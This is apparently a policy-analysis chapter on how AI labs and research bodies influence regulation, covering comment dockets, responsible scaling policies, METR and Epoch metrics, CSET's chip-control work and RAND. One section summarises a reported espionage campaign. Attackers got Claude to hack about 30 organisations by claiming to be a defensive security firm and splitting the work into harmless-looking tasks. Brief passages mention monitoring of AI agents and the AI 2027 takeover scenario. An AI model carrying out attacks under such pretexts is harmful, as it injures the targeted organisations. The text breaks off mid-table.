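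In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety tests. California now requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new model, but labs still choose most of the tests.

Economic usage reports draw on customers' conversations. Anthropic's first Economic Index report, in February 2025, sorted about a million Claude conversations by the occupational tasks they resembled. OpenAI published a similar study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations that September. A survey of workers could hardly provide as much detail as either study, but each covers only one company's customers. Computing tasks, mostly programming, made up 37% of the Claude conversations, while about 4% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. The two companies used different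 categories, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a labour ministry that read only one of these reports would get a skewed picture of how people use AI.

Threat reports describe people whom a lab has caught misusing its models. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Threat reports are the hardest lab publications to check, because only the lab, the attacker and perhaps the victims saw the events. Researchers can rerun many of a system card's tests once the model is released, and they can compare usage figures with surveys.

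### The cyber-espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic said that in mid-September it had detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got into a small number of the organisations.

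According to Anthropic, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which slowed the attackers.

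Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims and did not give its evidence that China was responsible. It did not explain how it arrived at the 80 to 90% figure, which depends on how one divides an operation into tasks. It also left out indicators of compromise, such as the intruder's internet addresses, which security firms usually publish so that others can search their own systems for the same intruder. The first version said Claude made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, but readers could not have confirmed the error from the report itself.

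Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, immediately cited the report in calling for AI regulation to become a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought the aim was to regulate freely downloadable models, like those Meta released, out of existence. Several security researchers doubted that attackers were getting so much more out of Claude than other users could. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify, and in December a senior Anthropic researcher appeared before it.

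Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding details, since victims seldom want publicity and the attackers had mostly used common tools that leave few distinctive traces. It also said it had informed the victims and the authorities, so some officials may have seen more than the public did. Security experts knew what a threat report normally contains, so they held the omissions against Anthropic, as the theory of verifiable disclosure predicts. Most legislators, however, would not have noticed them.

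Part of the account later became more plausible when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in the British institute's simulated attack, which showed that models can do this kind of work. That result cannot confirm who attacked whom in September 2025 or how much of the work Claude did.

### What 2,664 comments cite

The timing of public comments depends on when a government agency invites them, whereas labs can publish reports when they choose. A US agency that wants to make a rule normally has to publish a draft, let anyone comment in writing and consider the comments before finalising the rule. Agencies also ask for comments earlier, when they only want information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that commenters submit in such consultations on AI.

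Tran and colleagues searched the government's official journal for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". From the 208 results, they kept 40 dockets (the public files that agencies open on a proposal or request) from ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The search returned 13,698 comments. They dropped 10,452 for being shorter than two pages and also removed unreadable files and near-copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. One of their statistical models covers all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, so the other 14 may have had no comments left after the filtering.

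Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then extracted each citation and the sentence containing it. The team gave it separate instructions for comments that used hyperlinks, footnotes or reference lists, and tested it against about a hundred comments they had labelled by hand. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 means that it found every citation and added no false ones. Simple rules, such as treating any address ending in .gov as a government source, sorted most of the citations by type. Claude Opus 5 searched the web for sources the rules could not place. The team checked 623 of its confident answers and found that 620 were right.

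The result was 26,540 citations. Websites made up 54% of them, research articles 20%, government documents 19% and legal sources 6%.

Longer comments cite more, so a simple average could mistake wordiness for diligence. Tran and colleagues therefore used a model that separates the two:

log(expected citations) = 1.389 + type + 1.261 × (log words − average log words) + organisation + docket

The "type" term is zero for businesses and 0.876 for universities. The last two terms allow for organisations that habitually cite a lot and for dockets where comments tend to have many citations. The formula gives e^1.389, or about 4 citations, for a business comment of typical length, and e^(1.389 + 0.876), or 9.6, for a university comment of the same length, which is 2.4 times as many. Doubling a comment's length also multiplies the expected number by 2.4.

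| Commenter | All citations, relative to businesses | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 9.6 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The first four groups do not differ reliably in total citations, but all four cite more than businesses. Universities' lead comes mostly from research articles. Civil society organisations cite every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses do. Trade associations cite legal sources about 3.3 times as often as businesses, although many of their members are businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write from experience and leave the legal sources to their associations. If so, the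 figure for businesses understates how much evidence industry as a whole provides.

"Business" here means any firm that commented, from a hospital chain to a software startup, so the 2.4 figure does not compare universities with frontier labs. Citations are also a poor measure of the evidence labs can offer. If a lab described an unpublished security incident in its comment, the description would not count as a citation, and a link to a system card on the lab's website would be classed as a website, just like a link to a news story.

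### Who cites themselves?

Tran and colleagues found that self-citation is common across all types of organisation. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, and no type of organisation did so reliably more than the rest. The researchers had expected industry to cite its own evidence more than others did, as earlier research on food companies had found. But 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions.

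Of the businesses' 117 citations to their own research, 75 (64%) were to preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before other experts have reviewed them. The share was 49% for civil society organisations and 38% for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research. They made up 42% of all research citations in the comments, including citations to other people's work, and that overall share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the distinct preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

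The 64% is therefore a modest warning sign. With 117 citations, the margin of error runs from 55% to 72%, and that range holds only if each citation is an independent choice. A few large firms may account for many of them. Company researchers may also have less reason than academics to go through peer review. Tran and colleagues describe the pattern as a lead for further study, but they also state in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. This contradicts their figures, in which 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses.

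### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished several roles that experts can play in policy. An honest broker sets out the choices and the evidence on each, while an issue advocate uses evidence to argue for one of them. A science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others. Tran and colleagues class civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cite many kinds of source. They class universities and government bodies as closer to science arbiters because these mainly cite work from institutions like themselves. They class businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite little and rely on their own standing and experience.

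Counting citations can't establish these roles. By this measure, a campaign group that cites forty studies, court rulings and official reports in support of a single ban might look like an honest broker, while a company that compares three policy options without footnotes might look like an advocate. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment endorses, and that they did not examine how commenters used each source. They also suggest that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors, which fits the self-citation figures better. To tell whether a think tank is acting as a broker, an official has to look for evidence it left out.

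Their study is also relevant to "information capture", the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for regulated companies gaining an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle. Tran and colleagues found little sign that comments alone have this effect, because businesses cite less than other organisations. But their method would miss much of it. They compared comments of equal length, although length is part of the problem Wagner describes, and they left out the reports that some commenters attach. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits, and also had extensive influence before the formal comment period began.

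### Do comments change rules?

Many of the AI dockets never led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence made a difference. Research on other agencies is mixed. Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which should favour universities and research organisations. However, the regulators were describing their own work, and few officials would admit to ignoring evidence.

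Regulators do sometimes act on scientists' advice. In 2023 the EPA published a draft method for assessing the combined risk of phthalates, a group of chemicals used in plastics. Researchers from several American institutions replied that the method needed better reviews of the evidence and a fuller account of people's exposure. The EPA's draft analysis of December 2024 adopted some of their suggestions, according to *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*.

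An agency that cites a comment has not necessarily followed it. Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court. Levin (2025) traces how the legal duty to respond to comments became stricter in form when the Supreme Court began, about a decade ago, to treat it as a procedural requirement in its own right. Agencies therefore have to answer a detailed comment from a company with good lawyers, even if they disagree with it.

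The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen* examined economically important rules and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer wording, but to a significantly smaller share of the requests for a different policy. They wrote their longest answers to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed anything in response. A lab that asks an agency to clarify a definition may therefore do better than an advocacy group that asks it to start the rule again. Small changes can still matter, because the definition of a "frontier model" can decide which companies a rule covers.

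The number of comments alone seldom persuades an agency. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare* describes one exception. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had proposed to exclude people with Down syndrome from coverage of new Alzheimer's treatments. Their relatives and carers sent more than 1,000 comments, over a tenth of the total, and Medicare removed the exclusion. The relatives were asking for one specific change and had first-hand knowledge of the people it would affect.

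In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked whether open AI models, which anyone can download, needed special rules. It received 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals, 9% from firms and 8% from universities and think tanks. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared this consultation with similar ones in Australia and Colombia and concluded that officials in all three countries had failed to respond to the comments. Yet the agency's report that July advised against restricting open models for the time being, which is roughly what Meta and many of the anonymous commenters wanted. Because several parties wanted this outcome, it doesn't show which of them, if any, influenced the agency.

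The first studies of American rule-making found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, but later ones with more data, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that they did. If businesses cite less evidence and still get more of what they want, this may be partly because they have other ways to reach officials, such as meetings before the draft comes out. A British example suggests how much personal contact can matter. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* found that a Commons committee's report on e-cigarettes referred 47 times to oral evidence from 25 witnesses, nearly twice per witness, and 53 times to 102 written submissions, about once for every two submissions.

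Politics also affects which evidence counts. Furnas and colleagues found that committees and think tanks on opposite partisan sides seldom cited the same papers. If officials are as selective, universities' eightfold lead in research articles will help them more under some administrations than others. An agency may also give nobody a chance to comment. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, examined the rules that six science agencies issued in the first six months of Trump's second term, and included a category for final rules issued without a prior proposal.

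### Can safety language work against regulation?

Regulators also have to consider the purpose of a lab's safety evidence. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that techniques companies present as protection can also weaken oversight. They take the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the makers of file-sharing software designed it to get round copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes an existing law harder to apply, from change, which secures a more favourable law. He saw lobbying as the main means of change, and Yew and Judge add technology as another.

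Synthetic data is one of their examples of avoidance. Privacy and copyright laws cover information about real people and works by human authors. A company that trains a model on text or images made by another AI model can argue that neither law applies, even if the first model learned from personal data and copyrighted works. As an example of change, they cite Google, which asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final Act exempted it except for certain uses, such as high-risk ones. Others also wanted the exemption, so this doesn't prove that Google caused it.

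Yew and Judge's most important argument concerns safety evaluations, the tests behind system cards. Labs promise to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. This works only if tests can detect that level, so the labs describe their tests as scientific and rigorous. When a legislator proposes to make such promises binding, the same companies reply that the science is too young. In 2024, responding to SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models, Anthropic wrote that the field's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. Yew and Judge see a loop in which governments and universities help develop the tests, which makes voluntary promises look more respectable and binding rules less urgent.

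Deepak P.'s *AI Safety* (2024) warned that the concept could give exploitative AI "a veneer of safety". AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* contrasts much of the industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047 with the voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American government in August 2024.

The two statements in the loop are compatible, however. A test can be good enough to guide a lab's own decisions and still too crude to write into a statute, which is slow to amend. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. They chose their examples to illustrate the argument, and did not count how often labs use safety language to support binding rules. Voluntary promises also did not prevent legislation in California, where a 2025 law requires large developers to publish frontier safety frameworks much like those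 that labs had already written. The labs' earlier practice may have kept the law mild, but it also gave legislators a workable requirement to adopt.

When LeCun attacked the cyber-espionage report, he assumed the opposite motive, that Anthropic was using fear to obtain regulation. If critics can plausibly accuse labs of using safety language both to block laws and to get them, that language has no fixed political direction. Opponents of regulation can also make their case without it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes governments that dismantle safety oversight because they fear losing an AI race, and argues that this leaves every country less secure. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, evidently thought that safety language helped regulation, since he complained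 at the time of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*).

Yew and Judge have better support for a narrower claim, that officials can mistake a lab's description of a technique for proof that it works. They cite documents from the European Parliament's archive service about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge its own answers against written principles. The archivists wrote that the method "ensures" the model follows its rules. Anthropic trains its models towards that goal, but no training method guarantees it. The error did little harm there because the archivists were only describing a tool, but a regulator who accepted the same wording might see no need for human checks.

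Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, starts from a similar worry, that agencies lack expertise and turn to the companies they regulate. He concludes that legislators should pass fewer new laws and leave most disputes to the courts. Unlike an agency that is only inviting comments, courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, but they usually act after somebody has been harmed. If a lab says the science is too young for a binding rule, an official who has to decide sooner can at least ask it which test results would justify one, and whether an outside evaluator may run the tests.

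## How do research organisations shape policy without a model of their own?

A research organisation has no model for agencies to buy or fear, and even a well-sourced comment on a draft rule may change nothing. Research organisations have had more influence when they started earlier, with an idea or measurement that officials later needed, or when their staff took government jobs. Readers can trace several such cases through dated documents, from the first paper to the official act. These documents rarely show what would have happened otherwise, because officials tend to pick up ideas they already have a use for.

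### A safety concept becomes a legal duty

In September 2023 ARC Evals, the evaluator that soon became METR, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that AI developers state in advance which capabilities they can handle with their present protections, and when they would stop releasing or scaling up models until those protections improved. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer would have to keep users from getting that help and prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If it could not secure the weights, it would have to hold off building more such models.

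METR designed the scheme to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Labs would halt development if tests found dangerous capabilities, which addressed the concerns of people who feared a catastrophe, but they could continue until then, which made the scheme acceptable to people who thought the fear premature. METR also saw the policies as practice for regulation. Labs would try out the tests, outsiders would criticise the results, and governments could later draw on that experience and hire the people who had it.

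According to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, with four "AI Safety Levels". METR published its explanation a week later, but it had already been consulting others about the idea, and Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating it. The labs had reason to listen, because ARC Evals had tested early versions of both GPT-4 and Claude and had no competing model to sell.

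The idea spread quickly. In October 2023 the British government put "responsible capability scaling" first among the practices it recommended to labs before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In September 2025, two years after METR's proposal, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish theirs. New York and Illinois have since used the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and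 Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

| METR's proposal, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: which findings would make further scaling unsafe | Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds |
| Protections needed to contain the risk | Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Describe safeguards and the security of unreleased weights |
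| Evaluation that catches early warning signs | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Describe how assessments affect decisions to release a model |
| Response: pause if protections can't keep up | Do not develop or release the model if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | No general duty to pause |
| Accountability, including criticism by outsiders | Publish the framework and explain any role for outsiders | Publish the framework and follow it, or face fines |

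California's statute leaves out the pause, the most demanding element of METR's proposal. It lets each company choose its own thresholds and then requires the company to follow what it wrote. METR had expected voluntary policies to be inadequate. Some readers feared it was recommending them in place of law, so in October 2023 it revised its page to say it did not intend them "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future".

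The documents are strong evidence that METR supplied the concept, but weaker evidence that the laws would look very different without it. Legislators often ask dangerous industries for safety plans and might have asked AI developers for them anyway. METR also needed Anthropic, which showed that a lab could operate under such a policy by adopting one. By the time California passed its law, most large developers had already promised to do roughly what it required, so they had less reason to oppose it.

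### Measurements that officials can use

Officials who write about AI progress need figures, and few agencies produce their own. In March 2025 METR published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR had skilled people do many of the tasks, most of them in programming, and timed them. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

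P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, a model would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. The best model in METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was close to this example. METR found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

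The measure was in official use within a year. Britain's AI Security Institute rated models' hacking skills by task length in a report on AI trends in December 2025. The International AI Safety Report, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, drew on METR's work in February 2026. It said AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

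METR's figures are credible partly because it publishes its methods, and partly because, according to the unsigned Longterm Wiki, it takes no payment from labs for evaluations, though it uses donated computing credits. An aide can repeat the result without understanding the statistics, which is useful but invites misreading. A ten-hour horizon does not mean a model can be left alone for ten hours with any office job, because METR's tasks are mostly programming problems with answers that a computer can check. The measure also becomes less precise as models improve. In February 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a plausible range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

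Epoch AI's data on computing power serve a different need. Several rules define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its line at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Labs often keep the number secret, so Epoch estimates it. When a model's size is known, a standard approximation is

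training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a model) takes part in about six operations for every token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European line and below the American one. When a company discloses neither figure, Epoch works from the number of chips and the length of the training run, with a wider margin of error.

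The International AI Safety Report also uses Epoch's data. These citations show that officials and their advisers rely on the two organisations to describe AI progress, but not that different figures would have changed any decision. The American frontier laws still use computing power and company revenue, not time horizons, to determine whom they cover. Epoch's estimates help people apply a compute threshold, but don't establish where it should be set.

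### From chip research to export controls

CSET, the Georgetown centre, influenced a much more forceful policy, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories but depended on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands for the equipment inside them. Khan and Flynn argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that if those three countries withheld the equipment, China would find it nearly impossible to build or maintain advanced factories. They expected production to shift to democracies, so the equipment makers would lose little revenue in the long run. China would have to keep importing its best chips, which would let the exporting countries refuse particular buyers and uses.

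| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2020 to January 2021 | CSET researchers publish the case for controls |
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, recommends that the United States and its allies normally refuse licences to sell China advanced chipmaking equipment |
| During 2021 | CSET's director, Jason Matheny, and several colleagues take White House jobs, as does the commission's research director, Chris McGuire |
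| Summer 2021 | A cabinet-level committee approves an internal technology strategy |
| Late 2021 | Officials have a first plan for the controls |
| August 2022 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China |
| 7 October 2022 | The Commerce Department issues the rule |
| January 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands agree to follow |

The rule came about two and a half years after the first paper. The evidence for CSET's part is unusually direct, because some of the people who proposed the controls went on to design them. For The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Several described Tarun Chhabra, who had come from CSET, as a key architect of the policy. Gregory Allen, who works at a different think tank, named CSET and the national commission as the two most influential institutions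 outside government on the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also interviewed Biden officials and gives a similar account. CSET's researchers also answered the main technical objection, that China would soon make the equipment itself.

CSET kept supplying material after its people had left. In June 2022 it found that China's armed forces had used American-designed AI chips, according to the Stockholm institute ISDP (2023). This finding gave officials a military reason for controls they were already preparing.

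Other factors shaped the decision. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from Taiwanese chipmakers with a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology. McGuire told The Wire China that this showed the government had the legal tools. Biden's staff had orders to work on equipment controls from the transition onwards, so the demand came from the top as well as from the researchers. The Treasury resisted, arguing that China would catch up anyway and was better kept dependent on American technology. Chipmakers lobbied hard, and the Carnegie Endowment found that this slowed the decision and made the rollout more cautious. In August 2022, China held large military exercises after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and one official said the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

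Some observers date the underlying idea to before CSET. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it partly to AI alignment circles, including Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and accuses Washington think tanks of uncritically supporting the government's China policies. On that account, CSET contributed by identifying the machines and countries on which the general idea depended, and by making it specific enough for a trade official to write down.

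The rule was also tougher than much of CSET's published advice. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommended barring equipment sales jointly with Japan and the Netherlands, and placing only targeted controls on chips. CSET says that in July 2022 its researchers drew attention to earlier satellite controls, which the United States had imposed alone and which had hurt American firms. Three months later the government acted alone and set a presumption that it would refuse to allow sales of advanced AI chips to China. Once officials had the proposal, CSET could not decide how far they would take it.

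The second Trump administration closed the White House technology directorate that had driven the controls. In May 2025 it scrapped Biden's later rule on worldwide chip sales, and that August it let Nvidia sell a weaker chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could now make his case to the president in person. But the government kept using export controls after the directorate closed. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI chips* (2026) says the aim was to stop foreign countries from using advanced chips through data centres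 elsewhere.

### People who move into government

CSET's researchers could enter government quickly because a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Matheny used it to bring in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

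Republican Senator Ted Cruz had attacked such arrangements in 2024, arguing that borrowed staff might serve their organisations' funders. Most of CSET's budget came from a foundation funded by an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic later supported the chip controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper conceded that donors often back people who already agree with them, so a shared view does not prove that anyone gave orders.

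Fellowships do something similar on a larger scale. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in legislators' offices. Fellows help prepare briefings and hearings, and help draft bills. Because they work for the office, they may have more standing than a visitor with the same information, as Camp and colleagues' experiment suggests.

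Transformer reports complaints that such fellowships are too often linked to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of AEI thinks they do more good than harm, especially if skilled people stay on in government, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise when it could hire the experts itself. Short courses can also spread a company's views under a think tank's name. The Foundation for American Innovation supports a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

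It is hard to measure what fellows change, because their work goes out under a legislator's name and an office that asks for a fellow probably cares about technology already. A fairer test would compare the bills and questions that offices produced after receiving a fellow with those from similar offices that applied but did not get one.

The best-documented dispute concerns RAND, which Matheny joined as chief executive in 2022. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required companies that trained the largest models to tell the government about the training and report safety test results. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in that section. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

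In a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September, Cruz wrote that RAND had an "outsized role" in the order. He said the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made in Senate testimony. He also pointed to people who linked RAND to the labs. Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic and sat on Horizon's board, and an adjunct RAND researcher had been a director of OpenAI. Cruz argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny personally had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not rule out that his staff helped.

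Cruz was hostile to RAND, and much of the letter accuses it of helping to censor social media, which is a separate issue. But both sides agree that RAND contributed to the text, though they disagree about how much. Outsiders usually learn less than this about how an executive order was written. The match with the six recommendations is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks, because the official testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed, when RAND may already have known what was in the draft. The labs had also promised the White House in July that they would have outsiders test their models, so a reporting rule could have had other sources.

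RAND had several sources of credibility. It had advised the government since the 1940s, its chief executive had just left the White House, and its staff could draft policy text as well as give opinions. It also had money to build up its AI work. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $10.5 million in the month of the order, to spend at Matheny's discretion.

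The order covered far more than the section RAND worked on. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists privacy, discrimination, labour and the government's own use of AI among the order's subjects. A year after the signing, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had finished more than a hundred tasks on schedule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Advice written into an executive order can take effect within months, without a vote in Congress, but the next president can quickly revoke the order.

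### Testers become part of oversight

Outside testing of frontier models began as an informal arrangement between labs and a few researchers. OpenAI let ARC Evals try early versions of GPT-4 and described the results when it released the model in March 2023. That September, the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce named ARC Evals among its first partners. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November and is now called the AI Security Institute. Within eight months of GPT-4's release, the government had therefore set up its own body to do work that ARC Evals, a small non-profit, had helped to pioneer. The Bletchley Park summit and public alarm about ChatGPT influenced the timing more, but the taskforce needed people who already knew how to run the tests.

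Governments have since considered making such tests compulsory. In May 2026, while the White House was considering the June order, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that labs might be allowed to release risky models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", in remarks quoted by the advocacy group Encode. The order Trump signed kept the tests voluntary.

Testers have also begun to examine labs' internal systems. In 2026 METR ran a pilot exercise on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). METR needed access inside the company because outsiders cannot examine such a system by testing a released model.

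That access still depends on the lab's consent. In a separate investigation at OpenAI the same year, METR was due to spend two days on site. OpenAI then invited it back twice to examine more data and run more experiments, according to a passage from METR's report quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. If OpenAI had declined to extend the visit, METR would have had to publish only what it could learn in two days.

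Illinois has made part of this access a legal right. Under a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini, the company must give the auditor everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but may insist on security and confidentiality measures. The auditor must also be independent and suitably experienced (DLA Piper, 2026).

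The audit under the Illinois law covers whether a company has substantially followed its own safety framework. The law therefore gives METR's 2023 concept an enforcement mechanism, but it keeps the concept's weakness of letting companies write the standard, so a lab with lax thresholds could pass every year. Auditors must report a lab that skipped a promised test, but they may have no formal grounds to object if they think the promised tests are too easy.

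The Illinois law came more than three years after ARC Evals' work on GPT-4, and the first compulsory audits will come nearly five years after that work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates also sought audits in California and New York, but legislators there dropped them. It describes the delay until 2028 as time to build enough auditing skill. Evaluators' past work made the requirement look feasible, though the advocates who campaigned for it probably did more to get it passed. Other governments may copy it. Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verifiers, and the draft federal bill from Obernolte and Trahan would have the government license them.

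### A scenario that reached the vice-president

Research can also reach officials through the press and the public. On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly surpass humans. It has two endings, one in which a race with China leads to human extinction and another in which the leading American developer slows down and keeps control. Supplements explained the technical reasoning, and one of them extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend.

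Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance at OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares without the promise, but he could not have counted on that. By the test of costly signals, his refusal was strong evidence that he believed his warnings, though not that his dates were right.

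Seven weeks after publication, Vice-President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Few think tanks can point to such a senior reader. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would continue if the United States stopped. Although Vance had encountered the argument for slowing down, the AI plan that the administration published two months later aimed at "global dominance" in the technology, as The Wire China recounts.

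## How independent are research organisations?

A policymaker can work out most of a lab's interests from what it sells, but research organisations sell little, so their interests are harder to see. They depend on donations, contracts and free access to models, and anyone who can withdraw these has some power over what they study and publish, even without giving orders. For example, a researcher who hopes to have a grant renewed may avoid questions that might upset the funder.

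| What an organisation depends on | How it could bend findings | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
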